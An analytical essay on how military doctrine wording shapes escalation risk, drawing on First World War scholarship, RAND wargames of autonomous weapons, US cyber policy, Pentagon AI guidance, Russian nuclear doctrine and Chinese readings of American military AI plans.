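The First World War is the standard historical reason to worry about offensive doctrine. In 1984 the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder each published an article in *International Security* on what they called the "cult of the offensive". Before 1914 European armies taught that attack would beat defence, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways mostly helped the defender. Van Evera argued that this belief made war more likely. A state that expects attackers to win sees a large gain in moving first and a risk of disaster in waiting, so its generals demand mobilisation as soon as a rival seems to be mobilising. If it is losing ground to a rival, it also has more reason to fight now.

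Snyder argued that general staffs clung to an offensive doctrine that the evidence did not support largely because it suited them. Offensive campaigns need big armies and elaborate planning, and they give officers a reason to keep civilians out of the details.

Germany's war plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready. That required the army to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days, so German mobilisation led almost immediately to the invasion of a neutral country. Russian generals told Tsar Nicholas II that mobilising only against Austria-Hungary would wreck the timetable for mobilising against Germany. The tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening, then gave in and approved it again the next day.

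Other scholars think political aims explain the war better. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders sought dominance in Europe and accepted the risk of a general war to get it. In 2007 Keir Lieber drew on newer archival research to argue that German planners did not expect a quick, easy victory and that their leaders went to war anyway. If he is right, a mistaken faith in the offensive can't have drawn them into the war. Scott Sagan had raised a different objection in 1986, arguing that France and Russia adopted offensive plans because their alliance required them. If Russia had stayed behind its own border, Germany could have sent nearly all its forces against France.

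The critics are probably right that the First World War began because Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia, and revising an infantry manual would not have changed that aim. Doctrine better explains how a war in the Balkans spread to Belgium within a week.

Events in Berlin on 1 August 1914 suggest that a political leader could briefly halt his army but could not use an option that nobody had prepared. After a misleading report that Britain might keep France out of the war, Kaiser Wilhelm II told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. His staff had stopped updating its plan for a mainly eastern war the year before. Wilhelm did order a halt at the Luxembourg border, which lasted until a correction arrived from London that night. A president in a future crisis might likewise be able to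 recall a fleet of autonomous boats but not to require human approval for each shot, if nobody had built the software and radio links for it.

### Conventional attacks that threaten nuclear weapons

In a 1982 article and in the book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen argued that a non-nuclear war between NATO and the Soviet Union could turn nuclear even if no leader wanted a wider war. NATO aircraft would try to destroy Soviet radars and air defences early so that bombers could get through, but some of that equipment also helped to warn and protect Soviet nuclear forces. American submarines would hunt Soviet submarines in northern waters, including those that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm them, and use their nuclear weapons while they still had them.

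Officers could bring this about just by following standard doctrine competently. Posen thought that armed forces' preference for offensive operations and civilians' reluctance to look closely at military plans made it more likely.

Burgess Laird, a researcher at the think tank RAND, applies the argument to autonomous weapons in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). In his scenario, set in the Baltic region around 2030, NATO is trying to expel a Russian invasion force. It sends drone swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO considers this a normal part of a conventional campaign, but Moscow could see it as the start of an attack on the networks that its nuclear arsenal relies on.

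A swarm with orders to suppress air defences might attack any radar that switches on, including one that a cautious planner would have left alone. A small change in the wording of the rules of engagement could make this much less likely. The rules could list the radars and command posts that also serve nuclear forces, and require a political leader to approve any attack on them. This would only help if planners knew which sites those were and programmed the swarm to follow the rule.

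Events in Ukraine count against the strongest version of Posen's argument. Ukrainian drones struck Russian early-warning radars in May 2024 and destroyed bombers that could carry nuclear weapons in June 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed up with a disarming strike, so Russian leaders had less to fear than they would if the drones were American.

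### Speed, and one wargame

Writers on AI tend to worry more about speed than about the offensive. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), some Chinese officers expect combat to become too fast for people to control, and some Americans expect the same and call it "hyperwar". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the related fear of "flash wars" and the worry that planners will rely on brittle software whose reasoning they can't inspect.

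RAND's Laird describes a scenario in which one side slows its attacks to signal restraint or make room for talks. The other side's weapons, programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity, respond to the lull by attacking harder. The weapons work as programmed, but the instruction leaves no room for diplomacy. A human commander given the same instruction might question why the attacks had slowed. Laird's scenario is probably the clearest example of how a doctrine's wording, copied into a weapon's settings, could lower the threshold for escalation.

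Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) to explore whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines were making decisions at that speed. It was set in a future in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems.

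In a wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said in RAND's interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Her team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but the simulated conflict grew until people died, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

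The players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A state could instruct its commanders to do the same in written doctrine. A player may give a fleet more autonomy only to send a message, but the change also affects when the weapons fire. If a rival then makes an ambiguous move, the fleet may attack before anyone can explain the message.

This was only one game, so we can't use it to estimate how often autonomous systems would cause escalation, and there was no matching game with crewed ships or slower rules for comparison. The result also depends partly on people's assumptions about how imaginary machines would behave. The players knew that nobody would die, which may have made them bolder than real leaders. Wong and colleagues called the study exploratory and asked for more games. They also recommended that planners assess the escalatory potential of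 new operating concepts as well as new weapons, which is close to asking for a test of doctrine.

Breaking Defense describes a later game, which Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution helped develop, about a crisis in the South China Sea between American and Chinese forces with many unmanned boats, submarines and aircraft. One complication was that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link works. A rule that keeps a person in the loop is therefore less reassuring, because that person may see the crisis through only one camera. Researchers have also had language models play such games many times, which makes comparisons easier but replaces the human players.

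CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) is broader. It identifies five pathways by which military AI could raise the risk of war, or the threat of nuclear war, between the two countries:

- Separate improvements in capability add up to a Chinese military advantage.
- AI changes how leaders make decisions and what information they receive.
- Both sides use uncrewed autonomous systems.
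- AI improves intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.
- AI changes command, control and communications.

All five start with what the technology can do. Doctrine probably has the most influence over decision-making, autonomous systems and command, because those need written rules on who may act and when. It has less influence over surveillance. Better software for finding mobile missile launchers would worry the state that owns them, whatever the doctrine of the state using the software, and would add to the danger Posen described.

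Doctrine wording can still affect the balance of capabilities by directing investment. In 2020 China set a goal of accelerating the "integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization" by 2027. Mechanization means modern platforms and equipment, and informatization means linking them to networks. According to Stokes (2024), this meant that China would pursue all three stages at once. The goal guides what the Chinese military builds but does not authorize officers to fire, so any effect on escalation will be slow.

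### The test of "defend forward"

American cyber policy is a rare case where we can see what happened after a government adopted more aggressive wording. In a strategy published in September 2018, the Pentagon promised to "defend forward", meaning to disrupt hostile cyber activity at its source, even when that activity fell below the level of armed conflict. In practice this could mean entering foreign networks before an attack reached American ones.

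The military gained new authority when the phrase was introduced. That summer President Trump replaced the Obama administration's rules, which had required lengthy consultation between agencies and often the president's approval. The new order, known as NSPM-13, is classified, but it let the defence secretary approve many operations without asking the White House each time. Congress also passed a law that treated secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which removed a doubt about their legal status.

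Jason Healey of Columbia University warned in 2019 that rivals might respond to more American operations with more of their own, though he thought the new policy might also ease tensions. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen argued the same year that restraint had helped keep cyber conflict limited, and that the policy put this at risk.

American behaviour did change. Around the 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, cut off internet access for a Russian company that spread political disinformation. Its commander, General Paul Nakasone, told senators in 2021 that the command had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. The Biden administration reviewed the delegated powers and largely kept them.

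The predicted escalation has not appeared, at least in public, and no rival is known to have answered one of these operations with armed force. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan examined past confrontations and found that cyber operations rarely led to escalation. They argue that such operations are poor tools for escalating because they take a long time to prepare, have limited and uncertain effects, and are often secret. A government that does not want to respond can usually pretend that nothing happened.

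This is good evidence that policy can change what forces do, but it doesn't show how much the wording mattered, because the slogan, the delegated authority and the new law all arrived within a few months of each other. The delegation probably mattered most. If commanders had still needed the White House's agreement, they would have found it hard to do much more than before, even with the slogan. The January 2026 AI memo contains many slogans but doesn't delegate authority in this way.

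The peaceful outcome may not carry over to autonomous weapons either. A sunken patrol boat with sailors on board is harder for a government to quietly ignore than a disabled server. Researchers may also have missed secret retaliation.

### How closely the Pentagon follows its own texts

Unlike "defend forward", which encouraged action, the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI mostly encourages care, and forces have followed it unevenly. Four of the ten AI projects in the Government Accountability Office's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, had requirements that did not match the guidance. But six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations, KJZZ reported, which is mildly encouraging because the guidance is partly meant to help teams find such risks.

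The wider programme has fared worse. In 2022 the Pentagon divided its approach to responsible AI into 64 tasks, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council meant to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because, officials said, they were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had difficulties during the gap that more collaboration might have eased. One recurring problem is that offices interpret the guidance differently, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes.

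The guidance lost force without anyone defying it, as meetings lapsed and posts stayed empty. The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed. GAO reports that under the January 2026 strategy, it includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. An office could follow the new version while dropping a restriction that its staff had previously considered responsible.

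GAO studied how the Pentagon manages AI and did not examine how wars start. But if officials test and monitor AI this unevenly in peacetime, a general caution in a targeting manual is unlikely to restrain a hurried staff in a crisis unless someone turns it into an order or a technical limit.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command shows how much faster a text can progress when a defence secretary pushes for it. When Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The same day he set up Project Agincourt to prepare for it. He named the project after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped beat a larger French army, and he expects cheap drones to help defeat expensive ships and aircraft in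 a similar way.

The Army responded within a day. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, issued a memo ordering it to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Telle told officials to prioritize fielding autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, among others, by fiscal 2028. He also told them to work out how to fit autonomous systems into at least six kinds of unit, and to add drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units. According to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the other services are also to set up component commands.

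Congress could still hinder the new command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. But the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special powers over budgets and buying that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee has backed a similar command with more limited buying powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for it in the annual defence bill as shaky. If Congress does not act, the project's leaders wrote in the memo that Vincent obtained, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

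Those authorities mostly concern money, testing and careers. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes Hegseth on moving "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units. He is describing how the Pentagon will develop and buy equipment, not who may open fire.

The command could affect escalation more slowly, by changing what commanders have available and what they are used to doing. Hegseth has said that the robotic revolution has "enormous implications" for doctrine. If so, the Pentagon may buy the drones first and then write doctrine to suit them, in which case the wording would reflect the change more than cause it. Another risk, suggested by Snyder's account of the general staffs before 1914, is that a headquarters with its own budget and career paths will want doctrine that makes its weapons central, and that its officers will come to believe that doctrine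 sincerely. The command doesn't exist yet, so it is too early to tell whether this will happen. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

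## How rivals read the wording

Foreign governments study doctrine too, and they can't ask its drafters what they meant. A text that one defence ministry considers purely defensive may look to a rival like preparation for an attack. This affects escalation only if the rival takes the text seriously enough to change its plans.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is the problem that a state's efforts to protect itself often make other states less safe. John Herz named it in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave the standard account in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. It can arise between two neighbouring countries even if neither wants to attack. One fears invasion and buys tanks. The other cannot tell whether the tanks are for defence, so it buys its own. The first country takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid, and both end up poorer and more frightened.

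In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence, as European armies believed it was before 1914. It also depends on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade another country, so building one alarms few people. The danger is greatest when attackers have the advantage and the same weapons serve for both attack and defence.

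Autonomous weapons meant for defence are clearly hard to tell apart from those meant for attack. A crewless boat that guards a harbour can also blockade one, and the difference may lie in its software, which satellites cannot photograph. It is less clear whether such weapons favour the attacker, since drones in Ukraine have made it very hard for troops on either side to advance.

Outsiders can't see the software, so the written rules are one of the few clues to what the boat is for. They are a poor clue, because a government planning an attack could publish the same rules as one that only wanted to defend itself.

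Suppose a navy announces that its ships will defeat missile attacks at machine speed. It wants rivals to know that a surprise attack would fail. But a nervous rival may reason that a navy with such good defences could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles fired in return. President Reagan faced this problem in March 1983, when he proposed a missile shield as a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union.

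Wording meant to reassure rivals can also worry them. If a ministry promises that a person will approve every strike in peacetime, a suspicious rival will wonder what the rule is in wartime.

Jervis pointed out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that the right policy depends on the kind of rival one faces. Firmness deters an aggressor, who would take mildness as an invitation, but it makes a frightened state arm faster or consider striking first. A drafter who doesn't know which kind of rival will read the doctrine can't know whether tougher wording will make war less likely.

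### Whether leaders judge intentions by doctrine

Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), tested whether leaders use doctrine at all when they judge what another state wants. She compared doctrine with three other kinds of evidence: the adversary's military strength, its actions that involve risk or sacrifice (such as invading a neighbour or signing an arms treaty), and the impressions leaders form when they meet.

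Yarhi-Milo studied British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials, according to her 2013 article, which presented part of the work. For each kind of evidence, she checked whether officials' beliefs changed when the evidence did, and whether officials mentioned that evidence when they explained their views to each other.

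Doctrine did badly on these tests. Global Policy's *Book Review* of the book notes that neither doctrine, military strength nor costly behaviour could explain why leaders and their intelligence services reached their judgments so differently. Leaders relied mostly on the adversary's actions and their personal impressions, while intelligence services mostly counted weapons.

British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain relied heavily on private assurances from German leaders, and he and his colleagues rarely treated Germany's rearmament as the main sign of its political aims. US President Jimmy Carter changed his mind when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He had personally asked Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to stop intervening in Africa, and he took the invasion as a betrayal.

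In May 1987 the Soviet Union and its allies declared their military doctrine purely defensive. A year later, in the Kremlin, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. The new doctrine doesn't seem to have been what persuaded him. His beliefs had changed most sharply after a series of friendly meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Global Policy.

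Yarhi-Milo explains the pattern partly by psychology. People remember vivid, personal information and neglect abstract, colourless evidence, even when it is very reliable. She lists the contents of an adversary's "doctrinal manuals" as an example of such evidence.

Her results don't settle how rivals read doctrine on autonomous weapons. All three of her cases concern Western democracies judging dictatorships, because dictatorships rarely open their archives. A Chinese leader might weigh documents differently. She also studied judgments about long-term political aims, such as whether a state wanted to expand. Doctrine is much more useful to a staff officer planning for a crisis, who wants to know something narrower, such as how many minutes will pass between a radar contact and an American missile. The wording of Directive 3000.09 is unlikely to convince Xi Jinping that the United States is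 peaceful or aggressive, but it could affect how early Chinese planners think they must fire.

Planners' conclusions may have little influence on civilian leaders, though. In her dissertation, *Knowing thy adversary*, Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence estimates of intentions either had no bearing on what the main civilian leaders thought or lagged behind it.

### "Escalate to de-escalate"

American officials ordered a new, small nuclear warhead partly because of how they interpreted Russia's doctrine.

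Russia's conventional forces were weak in the 1990s, and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 showed Russian officers what a stronger opponent could do. That year three of them proposed in the journal *Military Thought* that a limited nuclear strike could "de-escalate" a war by shocking a stronger enemy into stopping. In a large exercise that summer, Russian forces failed to hold off a simulated NATO attack with conventional weapons and then practised limited nuclear strikes.

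Russia's military doctrine of 2000 allowed the use of nuclear weapons in response to large-scale conventional aggression in situations "critical to the national security" of the country. The 2010 edition narrowed this to conventional attacks that endangered the existence of the state, and the 2014 edition kept that condition.

People in Washington summarised the Russian approach as "escalate to de-escalate", a phrase that appears in no published Russian doctrine. They worried most that Russia would quickly seize part of a Baltic state, then launch one or two small nuclear strikes to frighten NATO out of taking it back. In June 2015 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, and Admiral James Winnefeld, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that Russian doctrine included such a strategy. The two men disliked the label because they thought anyone who expected to control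 escalation with nuclear weapons was "literally playing with fire".

The Trump administration adopted this interpretation in its Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018. Most warheads on American submarines yielded at least 90 kilotons, about six times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Officials feared that Russian leaders might doubt whether a president would answer a small nuclear strike with such a large weapon. American aircraft carried smaller bombs but would have to get past Russian air defences to drop them.

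The review therefore proposed a low-yield version of an existing submarine warhead, later called the W76-2. Outside experts put its yield at roughly five to eight kilotons. The Pentagon confirmed in February 2020 that the navy had deployed it.

Officials argued that the warhead would raise the nuclear threshold, because Russia would no longer expect to get away with a limited strike. Critics feared that it would lower the threshold by making an American president more willing to use a nuclear weapon. Both claims could be true, since the officials meant Russia's threshold and the critics meant America's.

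The critics also thought the officials had misread Russia. Olga Oliker and Andrey Baklitskiy argued in War on the Rocks in 2018 that the warhead addressed a problem that did not exist. Russia's published conditions for nuclear use had become stricter since 2000, and its better conventional missiles had made it less dependent on nuclear ones. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, added that Russia's large exercises had apparently not featured nuclear use for about a decade.

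Defenders of the American interpretation could point to Russia's 2017 naval policy, which states that when a conflict is escalating, showing a readiness to use smaller nuclear weapons is an effective deterrent. Russia also kept far more of these weapons than the United States.

The best-supported account lies somewhere between these positions. Michael Kofman, Anya Fink and Jeffrey Edmonds of CNA, an American research organisation, studied hundreds of Russian military articles for a 2020 report. They found that Russian strategists planned to use a series of threats and limited strikes to frighten an enemy into stopping. The plans relied first on conventional weapons, and nuclear weapons became important as a war grew larger or went badly. Russian strategists did consider limited nuclear use, but it was mostly an American idea that Russia would seize land quickly and then use a nuclear weapon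 to keep it.

Rivals would also have been wrong to rely on Russia's published doctrine. In 2024 the *Financial Times* described leaked Russian military files from 2008 to 2014 that set out conditions for using tactical nuclear weapons. One condition was the loss of a fifth of Russia's ballistic-missile submarines. Experts told the newspaper that this threshold was lower than anything Russia had publicly admitted. The files included training material, so they may not describe what Russian leaders would have approved.

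Russia's foreign ministry responded to the small warhead in April 2020 by warning that it would regard any attack with an American submarine-launched ballistic missile as a nuclear attack that justified nuclear retaliation, whatever the warhead's size. If Russia meant this, the small warhead would do little to keep a nuclear war limited. In June 2020 Russia published a separate policy on nuclear deterrence, which listed ending a conflict on acceptable terms as one of its purposes. American officials could read that as confirming what they had been saying for five years.

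Nobody can show whether the W76-2 made Russia more cautious. Russia did not use nuclear weapons when its army retreated from the city of Kherson in November 2022, weeks after Moscow had claimed to annex the region. That counts against the most alarming interpretation of Russian doctrine, though a war with NATO would be more dangerous for Russia than one with Ukraine.

The timing of the American alarm fits Yarhi-Milo's findings. Russia's wording was at its loosest in 2000, but American officials became most worried after 2014, when the wording was stricter and Russia had just seized Crimea. Russia's behaviour seems to have led them to reread the text, where they found support for what they already feared. Foreign governments might similarly ignore a sentence about autonomous weapons for years, then treat it as a plan after a drone sinks a ship.

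### How Chinese authors read American plans

Researchers have studied Chinese readings of American military AI mainly through journal articles. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, published in *International Affairs*, covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that had both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. The study combined a reading of every article with software word counts.

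Ninety of the 140 articles mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined. The first article, from 1988, described American work on decision-support software and urged China to feel "some sense of urgency". Hardly any articles followed until 2015. Interest then rose quickly after two American events. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, including autonomy. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

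Many of the Chinese writers both feared and admired the United States. In 2017 Wang Li, who worked for a state-owned defence electronics company, argued that the Third Offset was meant to widen the American lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Others treated American documents as models. The White House published two reports on AI policy in 2016, and some foreign analysts found China's national AI plan of July 2017 strikingly similar to them.

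A few authors were more skeptical. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that adopting AI based on vague hopes could bring the Chinese military "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

The study is good evidence that Chinese specialists read American plans closely. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the plans' wording, because the Third Offset and AlphaGo came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The evidence is also limited because people who write articles about military AI tend to be enthusiasts, and the official documents are secret. The study describes an effect on spending and research, which influence a crisis only years later.

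Some of the Chinese authors also credited the United States with weapons it didn't have. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* reviewed 58 Chinese journal articles from 2016 to 2020 and compared their claims with public reporting. The articles tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes by citing outdated or inaccurate projections of what the Pentagon would buy. CSET compares this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, though it had only a handful.

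Overestimates like these matter for doctrine because so much military writing on AI is about the future. The April 2026 targeting doctrine predicts that American forces may need completely autonomous systems. If Chinese planners treat predictions as they once treated budget projections, some will assume that the systems are already in service. They might then plan for less warning time than they would really have.

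The writers in CSET's sample already feared that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, make its command networks more vulnerable and shorten its time to respond to an attack. They often named particular systems, such as an American anti-ship missile with AI features, which suggests that weapons alarmed them at least as much as policy statements did.

Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles, most by people connected to the military or the defence industry. Almost all of the articles that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Some writers feared that machines would act too quickly for people to intervene, and others that governments would deploy systems before testing them properly. Several worried that a conventional clash would turn nuclear.

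These fears conflict with older Chinese thinking about crises. Official military guidance from 2013 held that measured escalation could help China achieve political aims, and Chinese strategists have generally been confident that they could control a conventional crisis. A government that lost this confidence might avoid risky encounters at sea. Bresnick saw no sign of that happening soon and stressed that the articles are not authoritative guidance.

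Fear of uncontrollable escalation could make Chinese leaders more cautious or more likely to fire first. Like State B in the invented example, a Chinese commander who expects American machines to open fire at the slightest provocation has a reason to keep away from them. But a commander who thinks fighting is about to start anyway has a reason to fire before the machines do. The articles Bresnick reviewed show what their writers worried about, but not which of these a commander would choose.

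### The Chinese defence ministry's statement

On 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, accused the United States of giving AI too much influence over war. Reporters had asked him about the Pentagon's demand that technology companies give it unrestricted use of their models. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) reports that he warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said that the world of *The Terminator* "could one day come true".

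According to TRT World, Jiang also said that weapons must remain under human control and that countries should not use a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". China had made both points in its diplomatic papers years earlier.

There are good reasons to treat the statement as propaganda. American forces had just attacked Iran, the Pentagon was in a public fight with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, and China could present itself as the responsible power without giving anything up. Jiang announced no new limit on China's weapons, and his government was building the unmanned forces Xi had called for in 2022.

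However, Chinese specialists had been expressing similar fears for years in journals that few foreigners read, and they had little to gain from deceiving the Pentagon in an article about command software. The ministry was therefore probably exaggerating a real concern rather than inventing one. It would be easier to believe that Chinese leaders share the concern if they acted on it in a way that put them at some disadvantage, such as by letting foreign observers watch tests of their own autonomous weapons.

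Jiang was responding to a reporter's question about a contract dispute between a company and the Pentagon. The new version of the targeting doctrine did not yet exist, and he did not discuss Directive 3000.09, which was in force throughout the dispute. News of the dispute drew a stronger public response from the ministry than the directive's wording probably ever will.

### Each side cites the other

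American officials make much the same accusation against China. In NSPM-11, the White House says competitors use AI and autonomous technologies with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum gives no evidence for this. Ross Coffman, a retired American lieutenant general, told the journalist Jeff Schogol that the United States was not using AI to replace humans, but that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were aiming to do so. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when it detects movement.

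Each side therefore describes its own policy as responsible and uses the other's supposed recklessness as a reason to hurry. The pattern goes back at least to 2014:

- In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel justified the effort that became the Third Offset by pointing to Chinese and Russian military modernisation.
- In 2017 Chinese authors cited the Third Offset as a reason for China to develop military AI quickly.
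- In February 2019 the Pentagon published a summary of its first AI strategy, which gave Chinese and Russian investment as a reason to adopt AI.
- In April 2026 the Pentagon approved targeting doctrine in which "our adversaries' own advances in AI" help to explain why American forces may need completely autonomous systems.

The argument continues in the debate over how to revise Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one call for the discussion to include "what the adversaries are doing."

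Citing a rival to justify a policy doesn't prove that the rival caused it. An officer who wants money for drones will mention China whether or not China is the real reason. The Chinese journals offer some evidence that American policy influenced Chinese military thinking, since there was almost no interest in military AI before the American announcements. There is less evidence that American policy has depended on what Chinese officers write. The Pentagon had its own reasons for wanting autonomy, including the jamming of radio links.

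In Jervis's terms, the danger is that neither side can see when the other is only reacting. Chinese planners who read the 2026 targeting doctrine will find American officers preparing for completely autonomous weapons, but may not believe that Chinese progress is part of the reason. American planners who read Chinese articles on intelligentized warfare may likewise overlook that many begin by describing American plans.

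The same habit could spread caution. *The US Factor* argues that China often imitates American policies and that American norms, including on human control of nuclear command, have influenced Chinese positions. If that is right, a stricter American directive might encourage a stricter Chinese one. The evidence for this is weaker than for the competitive effect, because the documents Chinese authors are known to have copied were mostly about promoting AI.

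In NSPM-11, the White House also told the intelligence agencies to prioritize foreign AI policies that threaten the United States, along with the technology itself. This could correct the habit Yarhi-Milo found of counting weapons and neglecting everything else. But agencies told to look for threatening policies will probably find them, and the order doesn't require them to look for evidence that a rival has become more careful.

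### When the document is secret and the news is not

Rivals often learn about a doctrine without being able to read it. Most people outside the American military know the April 2026 targeting doctrine only through the Bloomberg article that NDTV republished. Russian outlets retold the article within a day, and their versions differed.

Bloomberg quoted the doctrine as envisaging systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring". Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, rendered this in Chinese as "under human control" (*媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用*, 2026). The Russian site 72news.ru wrote "with human participation" (*Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*). Both versions give the human a larger role than the American text does, because someone who only monitors a machine might never take part in its decisions.

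Other changes made the Americans sound more reckless. The Pentagon had told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". In the version on 72news.ru, a human is always "informed" of important decisions, which would be true even if a machine made every decision and a human learned of it afterwards. Life.ru, a state-funded Russian news site, wrote in its headline that the Pentagon "will entrust" AI with choosing targets in future wars, whereas the American doctrine uses the word "may".

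Accurate versions were also available. Mail.ru kept the words "monitoring" and "may", and the warning against relying too heavily on AI. Some of the errors elsewhere made the text more alarming and others made it less so, so they look more like hasty translation than a campaign to frighten readers.

Analysts in Beijing and Moscow can read Bloomberg in English, and their spies may have the whole document. The mistranslations are more likely to affect politicians, journalists and the public. That could still matter in a crisis, because busy leaders remember a headline much more easily than a chapter on targeting procedure.

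Governments discount what a rival publishes, because anyone can publish reassuring words. They tend to trust a document more if the rival wrote it for its own officers and did not expect outsiders to see it. The leaked chapter may therefore have persuaded foreign readers more than an official announcement would have. The Pentagon's reply to Bloomberg was easier to discount, because it was plainly written for the press.

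As a result, the rival trusts a fragment of the doctrine without having the rest. Bloomberg's reporters mentioned several of the doctrine's cautions, but a foreign planner who has only the article can't see how the chapter on the future relates to the procedures that American officers must follow now. Similarly, in the example of States A and B, B would know that A had moved its line but not where. B might stay well back, or it might guess wrongly and cross the line.

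The United States has the same difficulty with China, whose outline for joint operations is secret. Chinese leaders could ease this difficulty by publishing the parts about human approval, but this would remove some uncertainty that they may find useful.

Publishing the targeting doctrine would do the Pentagon little harm. It has put earlier editions online, sometimes after requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and the alarming lines are already public. Foreign readers would at least see the cautions in full. Publication would not reassure a government that assumes American documents are deceptive, and it might confirm some fears, because the line about completely autonomous systems would remain.

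The same problem is more serious with the revision of Directive 3000.09, because the directive is binding. Even if the Pentagon does not release the new version, parts of the explanation it must give Congress would probably reach reporters. Foreign governments would then try to work out from a few quoted phrases when American weapons may fire.

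## Whether promising an automatic response makes threats more credible

Most warnings about automation and escalation are about machines that start wars. Some strategists have argued that an automatic response could also prevent one, because a rival who knows that retaliation will follow can't hope that the other side's leaders will lose their nerve. The argument and almost all of the evidence on it come from nuclear strategy.

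### Threats too costly to carry out

The American economist Thomas Schelling studied how to make nuclear threats credible during the Cold War. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, a president who carried out a nuclear threat would bring about the destruction of American cities. Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that any president would do that, especially to protect another country. America's allies doubted it too, and in 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

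One of Schelling's answers was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Two mountain climbers share a rope, and one wants something from the other. Threatening to jump is useless, since both would die. But if the first climber shuffles towards the edge, where anyone might slip, the second may give in. Governments do something similar when they put nuclear forces on alert during a crisis, creating a risk of a war that neither side would choose.

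Another answer was tying hands, which means making a threat credible by removing one's own ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. The American garrison in West Berlin worked a little like this. A few thousand soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but a president would have found it very hard to stay out of a war that had killed them.

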